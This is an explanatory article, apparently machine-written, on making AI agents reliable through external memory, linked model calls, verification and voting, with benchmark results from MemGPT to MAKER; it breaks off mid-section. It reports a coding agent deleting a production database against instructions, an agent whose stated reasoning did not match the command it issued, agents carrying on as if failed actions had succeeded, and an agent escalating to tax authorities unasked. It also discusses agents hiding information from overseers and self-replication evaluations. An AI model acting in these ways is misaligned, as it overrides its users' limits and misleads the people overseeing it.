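# External memory, linked model calls and error checking as a way to make AI agents reliable

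## Model calls, memory and what it means for an agent to be reliable

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. On its own it can answer a question or draft a letter, but it cannot open a file or send an email. Since 2023, developers have been wrapping such a model in software that does those things for it, and the combination is called an AI agent. Agents now repair code, process refunds and search the web for answers.

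Models retain nothing from one request to the next, and they make mistakes. Developers mostly deal with both problems outside the model, using fairly ordinary software that keeps notes, splits a job into parts, checks results and tries again when a check fails. It takes experiments to find out how reliable an agent can become this way without changing the model, and the answer depends a good deal on what "reliable" means.

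A model call is one request to a language model. The model receives text, returns text, and retains nothing from the call afterward. Everything it can use during a call has to fit in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs tools, stores information, checks results and determines when to stop. Older texts call it a "scaffold." An agent is a model and a harness working in a loop of acting and observing the result.

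### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon. In the first turn, the harness sends the model a text input containing standing instructions, a list of available tools (read the calendar, send an email, change an entry) and the request. The model outputs text that the harness can parse as a request to look up Thursday in the calendar. The harness checks that the tool exists and the date is valid, then runs the lookup. The turn ends when the lookup shows that the user is free from 2 p.m.

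For the next turn, the harness makes another model call. Its input contains everything from the first call, plus the model's output and the calendar result. Without that copied text, the model would have no record of the lookup. The second call might produce an email to the dentist's office. Once a reply arrives, a third might produce the calendar change, and a fourth might produce a short confirmation to the user. The harness stops there because the confirmation contains no tool request.

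Even in this example, the model may pick the wrong Thursday, or the email tool may time out and the model may continue as if the message had been sent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats the agent as a closed loop for this reason. The loop can fail even when every output looks plausible, because the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on an outdated note, skips a check or retries without limit. A well-designed harness would compare the date in the email with the date in the request before sending anything. A verifier is anything that checks a result before the agent acts on it, and it can be a line of code, another model call or a person.

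### Notes outside the window

The transcript grows with every turn and eventually fills the context window. The usual remedy is external memory, which is information kept in files or databases outside the model until a call needs it. For example, the agent writes the note "prefers afternoon appointments", and the harness stores it. Weeks later, a search retrieves the note, and the harness adds it to the input of a new call. This improves the model's input without changing its weights.

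*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) is an early explicit design for this cycle. It borrows the idea from operating systems, which let a computer run programs too big for its main memory by moving blocks of data to and from the disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory, and external databases serve as the disk. The window holds fixed instructions, a small editable block of key facts about the user, and a queue of recent messages. One database keeps every past message, and another keeps documents and notes of any length.

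The model moves much of the text between its window and the outside store itself, by calling functions. When the text fills a set share of the window, such as 70%, the harness warns the model that space is running out so that it can save whatever matters. When the window is full, the harness replaces a batch of old messages, perhaps half a window's worth, with a running summary. The originals stay in the outside store, where the model can search for them later. Search results come back in pages so that one search cannot fill the window. The model can also request another call straight away, so it can run several searches before answering the user. If a function fails, the error message also goes back into the window.

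To test the design, Packer and colleagues asked questions about old conversations, each made up of five sessions of roughly a dozen messages. GPT-4 alone, working from a summary of those sessions, answered 32.1% of the questions correctly. With MemGPT and the full record to search, it answered 92.5% correctly. This is a fixed-model comparison, since only the harness changed.

However, MemGPT's gain is over a model given a summary that had lost details. At about 50 tokens a message, the estimate Packer and colleagues use elsewhere, the five sessions total about 3,000 tokens. All of that would have fit in GPT-4's 8,192-token window, so the test doesn't show how MemGPT would compare with a model that read the full transcript. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also gained much less from the same stores and functions, rising from 38.7% to 66.9%, so the benefit of an external memory depends on how well the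 model uses it.

MemGPT later became the Letta platform, and newer systems build on the same analogy, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). One of them, HiAgent, files an agent's memories under the subgoals of the task. All such designs are weakest at choosing what to move and when. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "memory blindness" for what happens when a harness archives too eagerly. The crucial fact is in storage, but nothing in the window indicates that it exists, so the model never searches for it. The opposite problem is retrieving a note that should have been left in storage. If a dentist moved offices in March and the January address is still on file, the agent can retrieve that address without any error in the search and send the patient to the old office.

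### How small errors add up

Memory lets an agent attempt longer jobs, which have more steps that can fail. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and every step has to succeed, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step job with 95% success per step succeeds about 60% of the time, and a hundred-step job with 99% success per step succeeds about 37% of the time. For a hundred-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

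The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing repairs a failed step. Real agents violate both assumptions, which can help or hurt reliability. One wrong note early in a task can spoil everything that depends on it. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

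Recovery matters more, and a harness can help with it. In the ten-step job, the harness could add a verifier that catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct result and allows one retry. If the retry also works 95% of the time, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole job about 89%, up from 60%. But if the errors are correlated because the model repeats the same misunderstanding at every attempt, the retry doesn't help and the job stays at 60%. Voting, in which the harness samples several answers to the same step and accepts a winner by a set rule, can reduce the error per step much further on suitable tasks, but it is also vulnerable to correlated errors.

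### Half-lives and falling hazards

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real job has. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, relating that time to the chance of success. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

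Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's early data, which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. If so, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as a radioactive isotope decays over time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

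Under this model, agents can reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% is about a seventieth. METR had found that 50% horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

A constant hazard fit the data decently. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the set, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is about 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord read the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and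 a half, which on a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at that length was still above 20%.

On February 4, 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, the standard next step up in complexity, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A better fit alone would have proved little, because an extra parameter always improves the fit.

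In terms of the 50% horizon *T*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, 99% success requires (*t*/*T*)^*k* to equal ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 0.0145. At *k* = 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of 10 hours, just under 9 minutes. At *k* = 0.6, *t*/*T* is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or about 0.00086, so the 99% horizon drops to about half a minute. For tasks longer than 10 hours, the success rate is higher at *k* = 0.6 than at *k* = 1.

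| With a 50% horizon of 10 hours | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (agents) | *k* = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The bottom right-hand figure is doubtful because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks it was fitted to, and no one tests people on tasks lasting under half a second. Ord gives a similar warning about agents. METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly at the extremes. The Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. If that ratio held for the 10-hour agent, the log-logistic answer would be about 10 minutes. Ord considers the Weibull slightly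 more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that the data do not settle the matter and that 99% horizons, which matter because much useful work needs at least that success rate, are "deeply uncertain."

A falling hazard may mean that agents recover from their errors, but Ord's 2025 essay had already noted that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. By the 30-minute mark, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, and the average risk has dropped to about 1.5%, even though no agent has recovered from an error. METR's data can't easily separate the two explanations, because they record whether an attempt succeeded and how long a human would have taken, and the hazard curve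 comes from comparing short tasks with long ones.

The overall hazard has fallen over the years, while *k* has barely changed. The web edition of Ord's essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that, for a curve of any shape, cutting the hazard at all times by some factor lengthens every time horizon by the same factor. This matches METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Newer models fail less often per minute of work, but there is no sign yet that their failures are distributed over a long task in a more human-like way.

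### Four dimensions of reliability

A time horizon treats each task as either a success or a failure. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised will also want to know how it fails. In July 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. A chatbot that New York City launched for businesses gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to the same question. A success rate would count each of these as a failed task.

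In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use both incidents to argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy, the average share of tasks an agent gets right. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton team argues that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will meet or what its normal operating conditions are. As a working substitute, they derived 12 metrics from four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical fields.

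| Dimension | Question | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy under tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence reveal when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
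| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which measures whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a person decide which results to double-check because it never varies.

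The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, or simulated faults in a fifth of the tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

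Accuracy climbed steadily across those two years of releases. Overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency was a particular weakness. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and they tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

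Results on the other dimensions were uneven. Most models handled crashed tools and scrambled formats well, but several had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination on GAIA stagnated or got worse. The newest models broke rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong.

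These results are tentative. They come from only two benchmarks, and 26 tasks is a small sample. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and the same model could have a different profile in another harness. Faulty test questions can also make agents look unreliable. When the researchers dropped the 24 flawed airline tasks, predictability improved for nearly every model, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. However, agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested, because the researchers, where they could, switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words.

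A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate work, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfectly accurate agent, but reply that current agents are nowhere near that accurate. How close they would need to get is a judgment call. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they distrust that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%.

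### Once in twenty tries, or every time

Consistency can be measured by running the same task several times and counting the successes. Researchers write the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds as pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed as pass^*k*. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out. An agent that gets a task right 70% of the time therefore has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three.

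Researchers estimate these figures from a fixed batch of runs. If an agent succeeds in two runs out of five, for example, nine of the ten possible sets of three runs include a success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 90%. None of the ten sets consists entirely of successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding in all three is zero, and someone reporting the agent's results could choose either number.

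*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Microsoft and several universities, reports the largest gaps between occasional and consistent success. The team built 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software, and ran each one 20 times per model. Code checked the final state of the records, so an agent that made the right change still failed if it also made an unauthorized one. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.4% and completed 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, averaged 51.7%. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

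Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are 9 points apart on average success rate, but 30 points apart on the share of tasks they completed every time. The Qwen model's figures also imply that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about 78% of the tasks, which makes it especially hard to decide what to delegate to it. Claude Opus 5's failures were more concentrated. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of them (0.665 to the 20th power). Instead, it did a large block of tasks dependably, and an operator who could identify those tasks in advance could delegate them with some confidence.

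Coding agents show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for software work beyond fixing reported bugs, scores for succeeding at least once in three trials were two to three times as high as scores for succeeding in all three. Results were better in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested agents on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical structures by computer. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with the OpenHands harness, had an estimated 78.8% chance of succeeding in all three of three trials.

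Which number matters depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a coding agent three times and keep the version that passes, so one success in three may be enough. An agent that issues refunds has to be right the first time, because a wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone compares runs. Failures can also be hard to spot. Li and colleagues traced about 80% of the failures they studied, on average, to agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup, and that sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Many failed runs had made valid changes to the records and ended cleanly, so a harness that checked only whether the tool calls went through would have missed them.

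## Auto-GPT and the first linked-call agents of 2023

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, two programmers separately published small programs that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, described the agent that became BabyAGI, a script with 105 lines of code. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT. A user could give either program a goal, start it and leave. Neither programmer had trained a model, so anything these agents could do beyond answering questions had to come from the harness.

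BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks outside the model. On each pass, the script takes the first task off the list and makes three model calls. The first call carries out the task, using the goal and some related earlier results, and the script saves the result. The second call receives the goal, the new result and the current list, and outputs further tasks. The third sorts the list by priority, and the loop starts again. The original script had no stopping point and no verifier, so it saved wrong results like any others, and those results shaped the tasks that followed.

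The storage was a vector database, which holds each piece of text with an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. To recall something, the harness computes an embedding for the current task and fetches the stored texts with the closest embeddings.

BabyAGI's execution step could only write text unless a developer gave it tools. The document *BabyAGI* by LangChain, a company that makes software for linking model calls, includes a run without tools. The agent produced a list of tasks but no concrete results.

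Auto-GPT had tools from the start. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post by stevenic on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces its main prompt. The prompt contains the user's goals, a warning that short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, and advice to save anything important to files. It also lists 20 commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running Python code, sending a tweet, starting a second agent and doing nothing. The model must reply in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and one command. The harness runs the command, saves the reply and the result, and asks the model for the next command. Auto-GPT's task list is therefore the plan, which the model writes anew each turn.

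### Nine turns to a marathon table

LangChain also rebuilt Auto-GPT from its own components and published a full run on GPT-4 in *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times*. The task was to make a table of the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years to 2022, with each winner's name and country. The agent could search the web, answer questions about a web page, read and write files, and process a spreadsheet file. After each turn, the harness could retrieve up to eight entries from a vector store of earlier steps. The run took nine turns.

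| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the web | No usable list of times |
| 2 | Search the web again | The model's stated plan was to question a web page instead |
| 3 | Question Wikipedia's list of winners | The agent has the times |
| 4 | Write a file | Four rows, with 2020 missing |
| 5 | Write a second file | The same four rows |
| 6 | Write a third file | Five rows, with 2020 marked as canceled |
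| 7 | Display the third file | A correct table |
| 8 | Display the third file | The same table again |
| 9 | Finish | A message that the table is done, without the table |

A user who read only the final answer would have learned that the task was complete, but nothing about the marathon. The table, in the third file, is accurate for the men's race but omits the women's race.

GPT-4 was capable of each step in this task, but the agent repeated itself and then failed to hand over what it had found. The self-criticism field was meant to catch such errors, but the model wrote "None" there in seven of the nine turns, including those in which it rewrote a file it had already written. The published log contains the model's outputs but not its inputs, so it is hard to tell whether the earlier steps were missing from the context window or were there and had no effect. A few lines of ordinary code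 could have blocked a repeated command or rejected a final answer that contained no table.

People who tried Auto-GPT itself got worse results. In *Auto-GPT*, Corin (2023) described a third attempt to get some use out of it. Asked to pick investments, the agent found a Forbes article and kept trying to download it. After a restart, it chose the "do nothing" command, and when Corin asked for some stocks worth buying, it repeated its plan and did nothing again. Given an easier request for one simple, healthy recipe, it returned a link to a soup recipe at an address that did not exist. Corin concluded that the agent was very active but accomplished little. A writer for Tom's Hardware did get three simple web pages for a made-up company, after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The writer had listed stopping as one of the goals to make sure the run would end.

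Some of the problems were bugs. Stepping through the prompt by hand, stevenic found that each of the model's replies went into the next input twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history. When Auto-GPT started a second agent to think up story ideas about flowers, the harness did not pass along the research the first agent had just done. stevenic also thought the second agents were unnecessary, since they ran on the same kind of model and made decisions the first could have made. Removing them cut the number of model calls roughly in half.

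The vector store did not last long either. Auto-GPT's introductory page listed long-term memory as a feature, and on April 18 the database company Weaviate published *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* (Shorten and Hwang, 2023), a guide to adding its product. By June 5 the guide carried a notice that Auto-GPT had temporarily dropped outside vector stores. According to Auto-GPT's notes for version 0.4.0, its developers were rebuilding the memory system and the old connections no longer worked. *Memory*, a later page of AutoGPT's documentation, gives the usual default as a plain file on the user's own computer. The project evidently could run without vector stores, and stevenic had completed a whole task by hand without finding a need for one, though this doesn't prove that they were useless.

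### The model as a processor

Few people at the time thought Auto-GPT worked well. What excited them was the design, which looked like something that would improve quickly.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that agents like Auto-GPT amounted to a new kind of general-purpose computer that operates on text instead of bits. In his comparison, the language model is the processor, the context window is the small, fast working memory, and the vector database is the disk. Tools correspond to the drivers that let a computer control a printer or a screen, and the harness code is the program. Millidge also proposed a unit of speed, the natural language operation, equal to roughly 100 tokens of output. GPT-4 performed about one per second. On this view, prompting tricks such as asking a model to reason step by step were the first crude instructions of a machine language, and much better programs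 would follow. MemGPT used the same comparison later that year.

Millidge also acknowledged that model calls differ from a processor's instructions, which have exact definitions and practically never fail. A prompt such as "Summarize this text" has many acceptable results and some bad ones, and the same model may return either. Programmers can build many layers of software on a processor because they can trust the bottom layer, so Millidge expected that single model calls would have to become much more reliable before anyone could build programs with many layers from them. He thought part of the answer might be error correction, as in computer hardware, which uses extra bits to detect and repair a flipped one.

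Whether error checking can make these agents reliable depends on how their errors are distributed. Stephen Fowler, who wrote about the risks of these systems in mid-2023, compared the problem with quantum computing. Theorems in that field show that a machine made of faulty parts can be made arbitrarily accurate with a modest increase in size, as long as each part's error rate is below some threshold. But these theorems usually assume that errors occur at random. Fowler expected language models to make highly correlated errors, and the problem gets worse when the component that corrects them is also a language model.

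Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, was similarly optimistic, based on his study of the brain. In Herd's account, a language model by itself resembles a person who has an excellent automatic command of language but cannot pursue a goal or remember what happened yesterday. People have executive function, the processes by which the brain directs its own work, such as choosing a subgoal, judging whether it has been met, and noticing that one is going in circles. In an ordinary chat, the user does this work by deciding what to ask next and whether the answer is good enough. Auto-GPT's harness did it instead, by prompting the model to set subgoals and evaluate progress. The vector store provided a rough version of episodic memory, the memory of particular past events.

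Herd expected each addition to make the others more useful. For example, if an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, an extra model call could work out which part of the job had failed, and the harness could then search memory for earlier orders on similar websites instead of for anything to do with hairbrushes. Herd knew that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops and thought the fixes were fairly obvious, such as occasionally asking the model whether its recent activity seemed repetitive. He acknowledged that enough such difficulties might accumulate for larger models to overtake the approach. Another participant in these discussions was more confident, putting the chance that GPT-4 with the right harness would suffice for roughly human-level general intelligence at more than 50%. Fowler gave a 5–25% chance that better harnesses would lead to general intelligence, or at least to a system that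 could improve itself to that point.

The weak point in Herd's argument is that the added executive function is mostly more calls to the same model. A person who asks "is this good enough?" may know things the model doesn't. GPT-4 may miss the same problems again when it checks its own work, as the marathon run suggests. Reflexion and other methods of the period, which had models critique their own failed attempts and try again, have the same problem unless something outside the model reveals the failure.

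### A proof of universality

Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an existing model with fixed weights can, in principle, run any algorithm if it has an external memory of unlimited size. Without external memory, a model that reads inputs of limited length and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so there are many computations it can't perform.

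The proof uses a very simple harness that keeps a table of names and stored values. On each cycle, it fetches a prompt from one fixed place in the table, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. It then extracts values from the model's output and stores them, including the next prompt. Schuurmans restricted it to basic pattern matching so that nobody could object that the harness was doing the computing itself.

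He used this loop to imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed set of rules, and a universal one can imitate any other. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. He turned each state into a prompt. In state A, for example, the model has to output text that leaves the current cell's symbol in place and moves one cell to the right. The output must also switch to state B if the symbol is a 0, or stay in state A if it is a 1.

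Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, with the randomness in its output switched off, and it returned the right text each time. No other prompt can come up, and the same prompt always gets the same output, so every step of every computation will be correct, however long it runs.

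The proof therefore has no bearing on how often an agent errs. It achieves an error rate of zero by limiting the model to 29 inputs and checking them all beforehand. An agent like Auto-GPT receives a new input on nearly every turn, and nobody can check those in advance. The construction also cannot detect or repair a wrong symbol on the tape, so even rare random errors would have added up over the many steps that useful programs take on a machine this small.

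Universality is also easy to achieve. A printed table with the same 29 entries could replace the language model, and the system would still be universal, because its universality comes from the loop and the endless tape. In 2023, Schuurmans reported that some models failed even at this small job, that the prompts needed careful engineering, and that he never got the model to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably.

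### Agents that think in plain text

Herd also argued for these agents on safety grounds. An agent that plans in English and keeps its memories as English notes leaves a readable record. Its goals are sentences, so a developer can add "avoid harm" or "let people correct you" directly, without training those aims into a network and hoping that they carry over to new situations. The harness can also run a separate check on every plan before acting on it, and call in a person when the check raises a doubt. Companies would have commercial reasons to build such agents anyway, so this approach would add less expense than most safety proposals.

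The failures described above partly support this. LangChain's readers can see where the marathon run went wrong, and stevenic found the bugs in Auto-GPT by reading its prompts. But in the second turn of the marathon run, the model's text named one command and the model issued a different one. Although nobody had trained the model to deceive, its stated reasoning didn't determine its action, and an overseer who read only that reasoning would have been misinformed.

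Fowler's objections start from the fact that words can affect a model in ways a reader would not guess. Researchers had found "glitch tokens," odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, and text planted in the training data might give ordinary phrases a hidden effect. Fowler spent a few hours looking for harmless-looking phrases that would derail a simple agent and found none, so this worry remained speculative. Ambiguity was a more immediate problem. The British tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported that he had asked Auto-GPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to alert the tax authority. His request was readable but left open how far the agent should go.

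Fowler also thought that these agents were easy to alter for the same reasons they were easy to inspect. An agent with access to its own files can rewrite its goals or prompts far more easily than it could work out which of a network's billions of weights to change. And since anyone could copy and modify the code, the versions that spread would be the ones other programmers found impressive or profitable, whether or not they were safe. Herd conceded that the transcripts would soon be too long for people to read, and that a model might learn to hide information in innocent-looking text. These objections weaken the argument for readable agents but don't refute it. Plain text still gives overseers something to check, but they also have to check what the agent does.

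### The scores of 2023

The GAIA benchmark soon gave researchers better evidence than anecdotes. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported that people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. They also tested Auto-GPT running on GPT-4. On the easiest of three levels, Auto-GPT scored 14.4% and GPT-4 alone scored 9.1%. On the middle level, Auto-GPT scored 0.4% and GPT-4 alone scored 2.6%, and neither solved anything on the hardest. GPT-4 with plugins scored 30.3% and 9.7% on the first two levels, but a person had picked suitable plugins for each question and so made some of the decisions for the system.

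The results were similar on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2%. The same model scored 11.7% when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it gave up on many tasks that were possible. That year ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help, such as setting up a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

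These scores are now out of date. By January 2025 an OpenAI agent completed 58.1% of the WebArena tasks, and in 2026 Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts at nearly half of the business tasks set by Li and colleagues. Both models and harnesses changed in that time, so the higher scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

### From autonomous agents to compound systems

In February 2024, Matei Zaharia, Omar Khattab and colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere made a more modest case for linking model calls in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*. They defined a compound system as one that uses several interacting parts to handle a task, such as repeated model calls, a search component or outside tools. An autonomous agent is one example, but a developer can also fix the order of the steps in advance and use the model only for the steps that need it.

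In their main hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of the problems in a programming contest, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that samples many programs from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 worked similarly, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtering them.

So many samples might be needed because a model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never, and only a huge number of samples will turn up the rare success on a hard problem. If the model instead had a 30% chance on every problem and its attempts were independent, five samples would include a correct program 83% of the time. The samples are useful only if the system can pick out the correct program. Contest problems come with sample inputs and their correct outputs, so the harness can run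 every candidate and discard those that fail. Corin's request for a good investment portfolio came with no such test, so the agent would have had no way to choose among a thousand more samples.

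## A million-step puzzle solved by voting on every step

Most steps in a long job have no test that separates good samples from bad ones, but a developer can still compare the samples and trust the most common answer. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this idea to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved a puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

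The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (six disks take 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

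The MAKER team at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The team chose it because one wrong move ruins the solution, and because anyone can compute the correct move at every step and measure exactly how often a model errs.

### One call for each move

MAKER makes separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy, but not the transcript of earlier calls. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model outputs one move and the resulting position, and the harness copies both into the input for the next move.

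The model therefore never has to plan. The researchers supplied the strategy and split the puzzle into steps, and tested only whether a model can carry out clear instructions a million times in a row.

For each move, the harness samples several replies and counts those with the same move and resulting position as votes for the same answer. It accepts an answer once that answer leads every other by *k* votes. In the main run *k* was 3, so the first three replies settled a move if they all matched. If one of the three was wrong and the other two were correct, the correct answer led by two votes to one and needed at least two more votes to win.

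The harness also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, such as a position missing one of the 20 disks, and samples again before counting votes. The team calls this red-flagging. Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted replies rather than repair them, as many developers would, because they argue that a long or malformed reply on such a simple step suggests the reasoning has already gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. In one of them, for move 539,011, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It found three legal moves where the strategy allowed exactly one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the length limit.

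### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose that each call is right with probability *p*, that calls are independent, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, so the vote on each move is between two answers. The last assumption is a worst case, because wrong votes are easier to beat when they are split among several answers.

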